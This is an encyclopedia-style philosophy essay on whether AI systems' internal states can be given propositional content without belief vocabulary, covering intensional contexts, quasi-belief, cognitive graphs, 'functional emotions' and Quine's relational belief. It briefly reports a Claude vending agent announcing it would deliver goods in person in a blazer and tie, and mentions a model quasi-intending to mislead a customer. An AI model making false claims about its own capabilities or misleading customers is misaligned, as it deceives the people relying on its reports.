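# Attributing propositional content to AI systems without the vocabulary of human belief

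## Content, belief words and intensional language

Propositional content is what a state represents as being the case. It can be true or false, and English speakers express it with a that-clause, such as "that it is raining". Philosophers developed the notion to describe human mental states such as beliefs, desires and hopes. People now use the same vocabulary for large language models, the systems that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. A programmer may say that a model "believes" a file exists or "wants" to finish a task. Philosophers disagree about whether such remarks are literally true. One can leave that dispute open and ask the narrower question of whether anyone can say what a model's internal states represent as being the case without using the vocabulary of human belief.

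In a hypothetical case, a language model controls a household robot. Maria's flatmate tells the robot that the red cup is in the left cupboard and the blue cup is in the right one. An hour later he asks for the red cup, and the robot opens the left cupboard and fetches it. The red cup is also Maria's cup, but nobody has told the robot this. Most people would say that the robot believed that the red cup was in the left cupboard, without questioning the word "believed".

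### Propositions, attitudes and the inside of a model

If the robot believed anything, it believed the proposition that the red cup is in the left cupboard. A German sentence could express the same proposition, which is true or false depending on where the cup is. Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. On one standard view, which Chalmers (2025) sets out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a proposition is a structure with concepts as its parts. On a rival view, it is a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been. The rival view is rather coarse. "The red cup is in the left cupboard" and "the red cup is in the left cupboard and seven is prime" are true in exactly the same worlds, so the view counts them as one proposition, although a system could surely register the cup's location and nothing about primes. The Stanford Encyclopedia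 of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) calls notions that distinguish such necessarily equivalent contents "hyperintensional", and belief seems to be one of them.

A propositional attitude is a state, such as belief, desire or supposition, that a system has towards a propositional content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* describes, attitude reports typically join an attitude verb to a that-clause. Either part can change while the other stays the same. The robot might believe that the red cup is in the left cupboard, suppose it for the sake of planning, or have it as a goal.

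Elizabeth Anscombe's shopping list example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, shows how much the attitude matters. A shopper uses the list as instructions, while a detective following him writes down the same words as a record of what he buys. If list and basket disagree, the shopper should change the basket and the detective should change the list. Similarly, if the red cup is in the right-hand cupboard, someone who believes it is in the left-hand one should change the belief, whereas someone who wants it in the left-hand one should move the cup.

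What someone believes also differs from what the belief is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Propositions* gives the example of the belief that Ford pardoned Nixon, which is about two men and has as its content a proposition about them. The robot's state is likewise about a cup and a cupboard, and its content is a proposition about them.

Such content could sit in a language model's weights or in its activations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the model as a network of simple units. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that training adjusts little by little until the network predicts the next piece of text well. The weights ordinarily stay fixed after training. Activations are the values that the units take while the network processes a particular input. Each word or word fragment enters as a generic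 list of numbers, which each layer revises in light of the surrounding text, so "cup" in a sentence about cupboards ends up with different numbers from "cup" in a sentence about football.

Chalmers offers a rough match between this division and an older one in the philosophy of mind, between dispositional and occurrent attitudes. A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. That attitude is dispositional, and its counterpart in a network would lie in the weights. An occurrent attitude is active at the moment, and its counterpart would lie in the activations. The robot's cup does not fit this match neatly. The robot's weights presumably encode that cups hold drinks, but they cannot encode where this cup is, because the training text never covered Maria's kitchen. The model got the location from a message and can use it for as long as the message stays part of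 the input. So during the hour between being told where the cup is and fetching it, the robot has something that resembles a dispositional belief but is not stored in its weights.

### Two tests for intensional sentences

"Intentional", with a t, means being about something, and it is a property of states. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, with the idea of aiming at a target, and Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. Beliefs, fears and loves are intentional states, as are intentions to do something. "Intensional", with an s, applies to language. A sentence is intensional if replacing one name of a thing with another name of the same thing can change the sentence's truth, and extensional if it cannot. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two words. For example, DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, asks whether language models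 have "intensional states", though "intentional" would fit the usage in the Stanford entry on intentionality.

The best-known test for intensional language is to replace one name with another name for the same thing, counting descriptions such as "the red cup" as names. If the red cup is Maria's and the robot lifted it, then "the robot lifted the red cup" and "the robot lifted Maria's cup" are both true. But "the robot believes that the red cup is in the left cupboard" can be true while "the robot believes that Maria's cup is in the left cupboard" seems false, since the robot will open both cupboards when asked for Maria's cup, or ask which cup is hers.

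Gottlob Frege raised the puzzle behind this test in 1892. It is usually illustrated with Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is strong and that Clark Kent is not. If the names were exchangeable inside the report, Lois would believe both a proposition and its negation, but she does not contradict herself in this way. The robot would be in the same position if the flatmate wrongly added that Maria's cup is in the right-hand cupboard. It would then have two pieces of information that cannot both be true, without having made an error in reasoning. Frege proposed that words in the that-clause of an attitude report stand for the believer's way of representing a thing. "The red cup" and "Maria's cup" would then stand for different ways of representing the same cup.

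The other test is existential generalization, the step from "the red cup is in the left cupboard" to "there is something in the left cupboard". This step is not valid for the belief report. Suppose the flatmate was joking and there never was a red cup. The robot still opens the left cupboard when asked for the cup, and the natural explanation is that it believed the cup was there. So the belief report can be true even if there is no red cup, unlike "the robot lifted the red cup".

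"The robot believes that the red cup is in the left cupboard" is therefore intensional on both counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* mentions that some philosophers, Nathan Salmon among them, hold that the failure of exchange is an illusion. On that view the robot does believe that Maria's cup is in the left cupboard, however odd it sounds to say so. Even those who trust the test grant that the English sentence has a second reading, "Maria's cup is such that the robot believes it to be in the left cupboard", which allows the exchange. This is a transparent report, which identifies the things a state is about without specifying how the system represents them.

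The tests for intensionality do a poor job of picking out the sentences that describe intentional states, although Roderick Chisholm proposed something close to this use for them in 1957. Seeing seems to be about what one sees, yet we can swap two names for the same person in a sentence about seeing without changing its truth. Anyone who saw the novelist Romain Gary saw Ajar, since "Ajar" was another name for Gary. Conversely, some intensional sentences do not describe minds. Even if it is a law of nature that all Ps are Q, and every Q happens to be R, it may not be a law that all Ps are R.

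A compass indicates where the North Pole is. Polar bears live there, but the compass does not indicate where polar bears live, because no law connects its needle to bears. Reports of what a compass indicates are therefore intensional, but only mildly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intentionality points out, because one quantity can be substituted for another when a law connects them. A galvanometer that indicates a current also indicates the voltage difference that goes with it by law, whereas a person can believe that a current is flowing and have no idea about the voltage.

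The points above concern sentences that people use about a system, and whether a language model can process such sentences correctly is a separate question. Baryshnikov (2025), in *Semantics of Intensional Contexts and Generative AI*, gave the older model BERT a sentence in which Alice does not know that the unicorn in her garden is the one Bob talks about. The model's vectors for the two unicorns were very similar (about 0.89, where 1 means they point in the same direction), and he concludes that the model cannot capture Alice's ignorance. The test is weak evidence for this, because two mentions of the same word in one sentence would probably have similar vectors anyway.

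### Three demands

"Without belief vocabulary" can mean at least three things, and people who don't specify which they mean can easily argue at cross purposes. The mildest requirement forbids attitude verbs, such as "believes", "wants", "hopes" and "supposes", in a description. A stricter one forbids intensional sentences. The strictest forbids all semantic notions, including "represents", "refers to", "means", "true" and "false".

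The robot might be described this way: "When the request arrived, a pattern of activation represented that the red cup was in the left cupboard, and what it represented was true." This description contains no attitude verb, so it meets the mildest demand, but it fails the strictest one because it uses "represented" and "true". It is also intensional, since replacing "the red cup" with "Maria's cup" may turn it from true to false even if they are the same cup. The description therefore avoids the word "believes" without resolving any of the puzzles about content.

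A ban on intensional sentences still allows some sentences that rely on semantic notions. "The pattern refers to the red cup" can be read extensionally, so that if the red cup is Maria's, the pattern also refers to Maria's cup. But the ban excludes statements of natural law and reports of what a compass indicates, which nobody would count as belief talk. The three demands therefore do not fit neatly inside one another, and the ban on intensional sentences is too imprecise for anyone whose real worry is content.

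The word "represents" also needs care. Millière and Buckner note that machine-learning researchers often call any activation pattern a representation if it correlates with some feature of the input. In that loose sense the word is shorthand for a correlation, and could be acceptable even under the strictest demand. Philosophers usually mean something that can also be wrong. A bare correlation can't be wrong, but the robot's state was wrong if the flatmate was mistaken about the cupboard.

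A list of numbers and movements would meet all three demands: with these weights and this input, the activations took these values and the arm moved left. Chalmers accepts that such an account might in principle predict everything a system does, but he thinks it would be very hard for people to follow, would not tell them why the system acted, and would miss generalizations. A second robot with very different weights would also open the left cupboard after the same message. The two lists of numbers might have nothing visible in common, but "both represented that the red cup was in the left cupboard" describes both robots.

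### Reductive accounts and circles

A reductive account of content keeps the word "represents" but explains what gives a state its content in terms that do not themselves mention content, belief or meaning. Such an account could therefore still satisfy the strictest demand. Fred Dretske described the task as working out how to "bake a mental cake using only physical yeast and flour". He started from the compass. A device of this kind carries information about a property if, by a law of nature, it would not be in its present condition unless something had that property. This account has the right form because its terms are all physical, but it may not be correct. The obvious difficulty is explaining error, since a condition that never occurs without its cause cannot misrepresent that cause.

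An explanation is viciously circular when it relies, openly or covertly, on what it was meant to explain. "A pattern represents the red cup if the robot uses it to think about the red cup" is openly circular. "A pattern represents the red cup if it tells the planning part of the model where the red cup is" sounds more like engineering but is covertly circular, because "tells" presupposes content. Chisholm argued that attempts to replace talk of belief with talk of behaviour always presuppose content in this way.

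Circularity is not always a fault, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* tells readers to recognize an intensional context by the failure of exchange, and then, when exchange fails in a sentence about the morning star, attributes the failure to the context's being intensional. This doesn't explain why exchange fails, but it does help a reader spot such sentences. Dictionaries similarly define words with more words, which is harmless to someone who already understands some of them. Stevan Harnad argued in 1990, in a point Millière and Buckner recall in connection with language models, that a system that starts with no meanings could go round the dictionary forever without reaching one.

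So how much harm circularity does depends on what the explanation is meant to do. A philosopher who wants to show how belief, desire and content are related can give a circular account, provided that the circle is wide enough to be informative. A reductive account has to explain these concepts in terms that don't presuppose them, so it fails if it is circular at all, however wide the circle.

### What hangs on the choice of words

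One problem with dropping "believes" and "wants" without replacing them is that it makes a system's behavior harder to predict. Chalmers gives the example of an AI system that represents a dangerous outcome, such as a war. It matters a great deal whether the system takes the war to have broken out or has it as a goal, and an observer without those words or substitutes for them can't draw that distinction. In the robot's case, the observer would know that a state concerns the red cup's being in the left cupboard, but not whether to expect the robot to take the cup out or put it in.

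Saying "the robot believes" also suggests that the robot has a mind, because people usually understand beliefs as mental states. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned early on that "knows", "believes" and "thinks" are philosophically loaded, and that applying these words to such systems strengthens the tendency to see the systems as more human than they are. The tendency is real. In a 2024 survey that Millière and Buckner cite, 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and people who used it more attributed more consciousness to it. This correlation with use does not show that the vocabulary causes the tendency, and a fluent chatbot might well have the same effect on people who had never heard anyone say that it "believes" something.

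Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that people reliably and literally describe language models as answering questions, and that answering makes sense as an act only if there are beliefs and intentions behind it. If they are right, a writer who avoids "believes" withholds a true description. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask separately whether a model has internal representations, for which they find good evidence, and whether it has the dispositions to act that belief and desire require. Their division leaves room for a robot whose states have content but that believes nothing. A vocabulary for that possibility has to keep the predictive use of "believes" and leave the question about minds open. Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" for this purpose in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. The term refers to a state that plays the role of belief in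 explaining behaviour, whether or not it is a genuine belief.

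## Neutral replacements for "believes" and "wants"

The idea of a quasi-belief comes from interpretivism, the view that a system believes something if saying so makes the best sense of its behaviour. Interpretivism goes back to a method of prediction that the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to desire, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it desires. The method works well on the household robot. Maria's flatmate told it that the red cup was in the left cupboard, so it ought to believe that. Its job is to help, so it ought to want to fetch the cup when he asks. Anyone can predict from this that it will open the left cupboard, without knowing anything about its weights.

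Interpretivists turn the method into a theory of belief. Under the definition DeVita takes from Chalmers, a system believes that p if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes that p. Roughly, an interpretation counts if it makes sense of what the system does and helps predict what it will do in a wide range of other cases. Dennett did not think this made beliefs fictions. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, explains that for Dennett the stance succeeds because it picks out real patterns, which people would miss if they refused to talk about beliefs.

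DeVita objects that this ascribes too much. By the interpretivist's definition, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, and a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the flat. He grants that such descriptions may explain the behaviour but doubts they are accurate, since Deep Blue might be processing data about board positions without pondering moves. He suggests that people readily attribute thoughts to chatbots because humans evolved an ability to guess at each other's minds, and this ability misfires on a machine that talks.

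An interpretivist can reply that the complaint begs the question by assuming that there is a fact about whether Deep Blue knows anything beyond the patterns in its play, which interpretivists deny. DeVita thinks there is such a fact because he takes words like "know" to refer to states of a brain with motives and a psychology, but this is a rival theory of knowledge and belief that interpretivists already reject.

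Jerry Fodor worked out a rival theory in more detail. He held that believing something means standing in a relation to an inner representation. This representation causes behaviour and has parts, somewhat as a sentence does. On this theory, a robot could act exactly as if it believed that the cup was in the left cupboard without believing it, if nothing inside it had the right structure. So whether interpretivism ascribes too much depends on an old dispute about what belief is in humans. Neutral vocabularies let people describe a language model without first settling that dispute.

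### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

Chalmers's definition of quasi-belief is the interpretivist definition of belief with one word changed. A system quasi-believes that p if one can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes that p. The scheme matters because more than one set of beliefs and desires can fit the same behaviour. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) emphasises that Chalmers admits he is stipulating what a new word means, not discovering something about belief. An interpretivist will add that the robot's quasi-belief about the cup is a belief, while a follower of Fodor will want to look inside the robot before deciding whether it is a belief. Both can agree that the robot quasi-believes that the red cup is in the left cupboard, and can make the same predictions from that.

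If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution is the most helpful and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, then other things being equal it will offer that solution. Congdon applies the terms to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which seems to quasi-believe that animal welfare is important and, judging by one episode, to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

Another question is what has these states. Chalmers argues that the chatbots people talk to are at least "quasi-agents". He thinks a quasi-agent is a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation and its memory, rather than the abstract model or a piece of hardware. This fits the robot fairly well. Other households could run robots on the same weights at the same time, but those robots would have no quasi-belief about the red cup in Maria's kitchen, because nobody told them about it.

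One objection is that language models are too erratic to have even quasi-beliefs, since a model may contradict itself when the user rephrases a question. Chalmers replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour, and that where a model is inconsistent, it lacks the quasi-belief in question. This seems right, but the prefix doesn't show where the consistent core ends. Suppose a model correctly states, whenever someone asks, that two drugs are dangerous together, but ignores the danger when it drafts a treatment plan. A doctor who read that the model "quasi-believes that the drugs are dangerous together" would expect a warning in the plan. "Believes" would mislead her just as much, so the example is no reason to prefer it, but a cautious prefix can't replace a description of where the model is reliable.

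Quasi-belief does badly on all three demands we might make of a vocabulary without belief, which are bans on attitude verbs, intensional sentences and semantic notions. "Quasi-believes" may technically satisfy the first and mildest ban, but its definition contains "believes", so someone who had no idea what belief was could not apply the term. Reports of quasi-belief are also intensional, since the robot quasi-believes that the red cup is in the left cupboard but not that Maria's cup is, even though they are the same cup. The term breaks the ban on semantic notions too, because a quasi-belief is a quasi-belief that something is the case.

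This is not an objection to Chalmers, who meant only to leave open whether the robot has a mind. But explaining belief as quasi-belief plus something else, such as consciousness, would be circular, because one has to understand belief already to know what a quasi-belief is.

### Generalized propositional attitudes

In his paper on propositional interpretability, Chalmers defines the new states without relying on belief. Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms of folk psychology, and Chalmers thinks researchers may need to engineer more precise categories for AI. A generalized propositional attitude is any state directed at a proposition, including kinds that ordinary psychology has no word for. Researchers can describe a system's models, goals and probabilities instead of its "beliefs", "desires" and "credences" (degrees of belief), and add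 other kinds of attitude if a system turns out to have them.

Chalmers also broadens what such a state can be directed at. A mouse has something like a map of the places it knows. No sentence captures the map very well, but it can be right or wrong about the world, and one could specify its content as a spatial structure or a set of possible worlds. He counts the map as a generalized propositional attitude. He even considers including states directed at things that aren't propositions, such as worship, which is directed at an object, though he admits this stretches the term.

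Chalmers's simplest example is a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Most people would not say a thermostat has a mind, so someone who describes a language model in the same terms isn't claiming the model has one. The terms still distinguish what a system represents as true from what its goals are. Chalmers hopes researchers will eventually build "thought logging" systems that list a model's attitudes as they occur. Such a list would be of little use if it didn't show which items were goals.

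The proposal is weak because it names a category without specifying what puts a state into it. Chalmers acknowledges that someone still has to define the conditions for these attitudes precisely. He does offer the constraint that a system with a desire will tend to do what it believes will satisfy that desire, and he regards this as plausibly part of what believing and desiring are. The thermostat meets this constraint because it switches the heating on when the temperature is below its setting. But the constraint only connects the thermostat's two states to each other and doesn't explain why either of them is about temperature.

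"Represents" and "has the goal" are not obviously attitude verbs, although a strict reader could object that having a goal is just wanting. But the report that a thermostat has the goal that the room be at 70 degrees clearly breaks the other two bans, on intensional and semantic vocabulary. It is intensional because, even if 70 degrees happens to be the temperature that Maria's orchid likes best, the thermostat hardly has the goal that the room be at the orchid's favourite temperature. It is semantic because it relies on representation and propositions. Chalmers thinks that a separate theory could one day explain in physical or computational terms what gives such states their content, and that at least partial theories are likely to be possible. He grants that nobody has anything close to a complete one.

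### Cognitive graphs

DeVita wants to say in more detail what a generalized propositional attitude might be. He considers quasi-beliefs inadequate for this because they describe behaviour as attitude-like and leave out the processing behind it. He also argues that an AI system might have rich internal states unlike any in human psychology, which an interpreter would miss by looking only for quasi-versions of human ones. In an unpublished paper of May 2026, he proposes drawing the path a system takes from query to output as a "cognitive graph". The path runs through an "information base", which comes from the training data, and the system searches this base for whatever is relevant to the query.

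| State | Path from query to output | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| K-state | query → information base → output | knowing |
| B-state | query → information base → output, plus a certainty value C from 0 to 1 | believing |
| D-state | query → information base × ordering of possible outputs → highest-ranked output | desiring |

The ordering in a D-state ranks the possible outputs "relative to some goal", which may come from the user or from context the system has built up.

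DeVita then explains each graph in terms of possible worlds, using the question "What color is the sky?" as his example. He draws the range of possible worlds that the question introduces as a grid of cells. Some cells contain the answer "blue" or one of its synonyms, and the rest contain other colour words. The system intersects this grid with its information base, which holds information about the word "sky" and about colour words, to determine which answers are true.

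In a K-state, only one answer remains, with the value 1 (true), and the system outputs "I know that the sky is blue." In a B-state, several answers remain with different probabilities. The system may report the probability of each or an average of them, and its output may be more tentative, such as "I think the sky is a shade of blue." In a D-state, the system ranks the answers and outputs the top one as a sentence, "The sky is blue." DeVita describes this as the model's "desire" to answer correctly, putting "desire" in quotation marks.

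A K-state requires a true answer, as knowledge does, which is puzzling because nothing on the path from query to output determines what colour the sky is. If the training text had described a green sky, the model could have gone through the same steps and output "I know that the sky is green" with the same certainty. DeVita could let the graph include the actual sky, but then a K-state would no longer depend only on how the system handles information. Or he could drop the truth requirement, which would turn a K-state into a B-state with a certainty of 1.

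The possible worlds are also a problem. A possible world settles how many birds are in the sky as well as the sky's colour, so the proposition that the sky is blue is true in a vast number of worlds, and a cell in the grid would have to stand for all of them. "Blue" and its synonyms then couldn't have separate cells, or different probabilities in a B-state, because replacing one with another gives a proposition that is true in exactly the same worlds. Different shades of blue could have separate cells. But the cells DeVita describes seem to contain words more than possible worlds.

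D-states have the most serious problem, because a ranking "relative to some goal" assumes the notion of a goal, which is most of what a neutral account of desire should explain. The graph also ends in a sentence rather than an action. If the robot's top-ranked proposition is that the red cup is in the left cupboard, the graph does not show whether the robot will go to that cupboard to look for the cup or to put it there.

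Still, the graphs avoid attitude verbs. "Know" and "believe" appear in the sentences that the system outputs, but there DeVita is quoting the system, not describing it. He does use semantic notions to describe it. The system compares the "content of the query" with its "information" to find out which answers are "true", and then outputs a sentence that represents a proposition.

The physical sense of "information", in which a compass needle carries information about north, doesn't suit the information base, because training data contains falsehoods and nothing carries physical information about something that isn't the case. Descriptions of the graphs are also intensional. The red cup is Maria's but might have belonged to someone else, so "the red cup is in the left cupboard" and "Maria's cup is in the left cupboard" are true in different sets of worlds, and a system could be in a B-state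 towards one and not the other.

DeVita presents his account as an alternative to interpretivism, yet he also writes that a system with one of these states must be "interpretable as" handling queries and information in roughly the way the graph depicts. His account differs in that the interpretation must fit the system's processing as well as its behaviour, which is a sensible requirement if someone can meet it. He suggests that the information base might correspond to a language model's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer revises, and that attention heads, the components that fetch information from elsewhere in the text, do the searching. He leaves it to experimenters to find evidence for this. Until they do, a search engine that ranks its results seems to fit the description of a D-state about as well as a language model does, so the complaint about ascribing too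 much applies to the graphs too.

### "Functional emotions"

DeVita's main example of misleading vocabulary comes from research at Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated why the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes appears to react emotionally. They found internal representations of emotion concepts that causally influenced the model's output. Each representation became active in a broad range of contexts that might evoke the emotion in a human, or that people otherwise associate with it.

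The researchers describe this as the model exhibiting "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of humans under the influence of an emotion. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests why a model would have such patterns: training pushes it to act like a character with human characteristics, so it may naturally develop machinery that emulates parts of human psychology.

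The label implies more than the measurements show. A system that is never angry could still have a representation of the concept of anger that becomes active in the right contexts and shapes the text that follows. Something similar presumably happens when a calm novelist writes an angry character. The word "functional" is meant to keep readers from concluding that the system is angry, much like "quasi-" in "quasi-belief".

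DeVita thinks the hedge fails because a system with functional emotions would have to function as the correct theory of emotions requires, and nobody knows which theory that is. William James took emotions to be feelings without cognitive content, Martha Nussbaum treats them as evaluations combined with judgements, and Christine Tappolet treats them as conscious experiences of value. Researchers who borrow a word whose meaning is this unsettled make the model harder to understand.

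This is too strong as a criticism of the paper. The researchers define their term by how people express themselves and behave when they have an emotion, and people could recognise an angry person long before anyone had a theory of anger. DeVita has a better case about readers, who may well remember "emotions" and forget "functional".

Shevlin gives a more useful reason for caution by distinguishing "deep" from "shallow" psychological concepts. A deep concept applies only if the right mechanism is at work, while a shallow one applies to anything that functions in the right way. His example is people with aphantasia, who report little or no mental imagery. They do well on tasks that other people solve by rotating an object in the mind's eye, but we say that they manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind of it. "Mental imagery" is therefore a fairly deep concept. Shevlin thinks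 emotions and bodily sensations are also deep, whereas belief and desire are relatively shallow.

If he is right, the hedge in "functional emotion" matters more than the one in "quasi-belief". A system could perform the function of an emotion perfectly and still lack the emotion, but a system that performs the function of a belief may have much less left to lack. DeVita cites a 2019 paper in which Shevlin and Marta Halina urged care in applying psychologically rich terms such as "perception" and "agency" to AI, and he treats "belief" and "desire" as comparable terms. Shevlin's later view of belief and desire is considerably more relaxed.

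### The case for using "believes" as it stands

Some philosophers see no need for a replacement. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans, that believes things, wants things and makes plans. They start from what anyone can observe. If a user asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands and answers the question. If ChatGPT says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and the user replies that Gareth Evans did, it acknowledges the mistake.

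The rest of Cappelen and Dever's argument relies on connections between mental notions. Anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about that topic, and anything that knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions have intentions behind them, and anything with intentions has goals. These steps take them from a correct answer about Paris to a system with beliefs and goals. They need an action only to be strong evidence of an intention, absent strong evidence to the contrary, and don't insist that such connections are part of the nature of the mind. They also think that theories of mind and facts about a model's computations are the wrong place to begin, because people can tell that others have minds without either.

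One familiar objection is that ChatGPT is just autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever reply that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. DeVita seems to make the same mistake in remarking that Deep Blue might be crunching data "instead of" pondering moves, since it could be pondering moves by crunching data. Shevlin makes a similar point, drawing on the vision scientist David Marr, who held that the same information-processing system can be described by its purpose, its algorithm or its physical parts, and that these descriptions don't compete.

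The other objection, that language models make bizarre mistakes, applies to people too. Children make things up and adults remember events that never happened, but we don't conclude from this that they have no beliefs.

Someone who prefers neutral words can accept every connection between mental notions with the prefix attached: whatever quasi-answers questions quasi-knows things, whatever quasi-knows something quasi-believes it, and so on to quasi-goals. The connections show that these notions belong together, but not whether the ordinary or the prefixed ones apply to ChatGPT. The argument therefore depends on the opening observation that the model literally understands and answers questions, which Cappelen and Dever defend at length against the suggestion that people who say so are speaking loosely or pretending.

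Language models are a different case because much of their output has a competing explanation. Shevlin raises this about models that describe their own feelings. A system trained on enormous amounts of human writing would talk about feelings whether or not it had any, so the talk is poor evidence that it does. In one trial, a version of Claude running a small vending business announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". This worry is weaker for the question about France. A system that answers such questions reliably must carry the information somehow, wherever it came from, and that may be most of what matters for the shallow concept of belief.

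A dispositional view of belief also supports using the ordinary word. On Eric Schwitzgebel's version, to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act, feel and reason as people expect a believer to. The match can be partial, and then neither "believes" nor "doesn't believe" is quite right. The robot would open the left cupboard, say "left" if asked, and infer that the red cup was not in the right cupboard, but it presumably would not feel surprised to find the left cupboard empty. On this view, the robot believes that the cup is in the left cupboard in many respects but not in others.

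Schwitzgebel himself has proposed a modified notion, "belief*", which Chalmers describes as an engineered version of belief meant to sidestep questions about consciousness. So it seems that someone whose theory of belief suits AI fairly well can still have a use for a neutral word. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum reject dispositionalism and list features they think real beliefs have. For example, they think evidence against a belief puts the believer in an unpleasant state that motivates a response. Shevlin thinks language models are unlikely to meet such criteria.

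Shevlin takes a position between Cappelen and Dever and their critics. He considers the proposal that people should treat a chatbot's statements as role play and talk about its beliefs as they would those of a character in a novel. He objects that a role normally has an actor, whose real intentions explain what the character does. If nothing behind the chatbot has beliefs or goals, it is hard to see why predictions based on the role keep succeeding when the system searches the web or works with other systems.

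He therefore takes seriously the idea that language models are minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs and desires but perhaps little else. Some people want to reserve "belief" for whatever goes on in humans, and he replies that whether to do so depends on what one is studying. Insects and vertebrates detect light with different receptor cells. A biologist studying vertebrate vision will treat the vertebrate kind as essential, but one studying vision in animals generally will not.

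Shevlin doesn't think the question needs a yes or no answer either. Human beliefs vary a great deal, from religious convictions to a passing belief about where one's glasses are. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't integrate this with their other beliefs, and some philosophers class the delusion as halfway between belief and imagination. Shevlin suggests placing states on several scales, such as how well they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other states in reasoning and how much emotion they carry. A language model's states would score high on some of these scales and low on others. A chess computer's states would be less like human beliefs, because they play no part in anything except chess.

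This makes the ordinary word less misleading, but it doesn't explain propositional content. Shevlin sets aside the question of what gives a model's states their content, and uses "representation" only in the undemanding sense psychologists use when they explain behaviour.

### How much a neutral word avoids

For some purposes, a neutral word works as its supporters intend, letting people describe a model without arguing about whether it has beliefs. Suppose two programmers need to know whether a model will write code for Linux or Windows. One says the model believes it is on a Linux machine, and the other objects that language models don't have beliefs. If the first says "quasi-believes" instead, they can go back to working out which libraries the model will call.

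However, it is easy to confuse "I am not claiming that these are real beliefs" with "these are not real beliefs". The second statement needs an argument that the definition of quasi-belief does not provide. Chalmers's definition allows every quasi-belief to be a genuine belief, although the prefix suggests otherwise. DeVita's letters K, B and D have the opposite tendency, because a reader who has just seen them introduced in terms of knowing, believing and desiring will probably keep thinking of those states.

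The dispute also returns when something other than prediction depends on it. Shevlin points out that law and ethics use notions such as intention and motive, and that people will want to know whether a model deceived someone deliberately. If a court learned that a model had quasi-intended to mislead a customer, it would still have to decide whether this was enough. Shevlin expects consistent norms of interpretation to settle such cases without the need for a theory of the mind first. Chalmers suspects that the dispute over what counts as belief is at least partly verbal, because the word is associated with several related notions, and a system might satisfy some of them and not others. If so, having more words helps, provided that people say which notion they mean.

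Replacing "believes" with a neutral term doesn't change the clause that specifies what is believed. One person says the robot believes that the red cup is in the left cupboard, another says it quasi-believes this, and a third says it is in a B-state whose output expresses this proposition. They disagree about what kind of state the robot is in, but they all specify its content in the same words, and none of them has explained what makes the state about the cup.

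## Saying what a state concerns without stating its exact content

Someone who doesn't know how the robot represents the red cup can still make a transparent report that the robot has a state concerning this cup and this cupboard, and that the state represents the cup as being inside the cupboard. Philosophers developed such reports to describe people and then tried applying them to dogs.

### Quine's two readings

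In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, W. V. Quine (1956) distinguished two readings of "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". On the notional reading, Ralph merely believes that there are spies. On the relational reading, there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be a spy. Wanting has the same two readings. A man who wants a sloop may want a particular one, or he may want "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do.

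The relational reading connects Ralph to a person, as a transparent report should, but it leads to a puzzle. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in suspicious circumstances and thinks he is a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows of a respected, grey-haired man whom he once saw at the beach and does not take for a spy. Both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. If we say that Ralph believes Ortcutt is a spy, we credit him with a belief he would sincerely deny. But if we say that whether he believes it depends on how we describe Ortcutt, we no longer report a relation between Ralph and the man himself.

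Quine's solution is to treat relational belief as a relation between a believer, an object and an attribute. Ralph believes spyhood *of* Ortcutt, and this remains true whatever name we use for Ortcutt. Ralph also believes non-spyhood of Ortcutt, because Ortcutt is the man at the beach, who Ralph thinks is not a spy. Quine denies that Ralph thereby contradicts himself, since it doesn't follow that Ralph believes, of Ortcutt, that he both is and isn't a spy.

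Only the object's place in this report is transparent. Quine did not allow one term for the attribute to be swapped for another just because both are true of the same things, and his example of hunting shows why. There are no unicorns or griffins, so both words are true of nothing, yet someone can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins.

### The dog at the door

Suppose a dog chases a cat and ends up barking at the foot of an oak. Most people would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and Donald Davidson asked in 1982 whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He doubted that anything could settle such questions for a creature without language. He also thought that a belief about a tree requires many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water, and he saw little reason to think a dog has them.

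Stephen Stich had raised a similar doubt in 1979 about a dog that has buried a bone. The dog knows nothing about skeletons and might be just as pleased with a good imitation. So "bone" seems to misstate the content of the dog's belief, and a better English word is hard to find.

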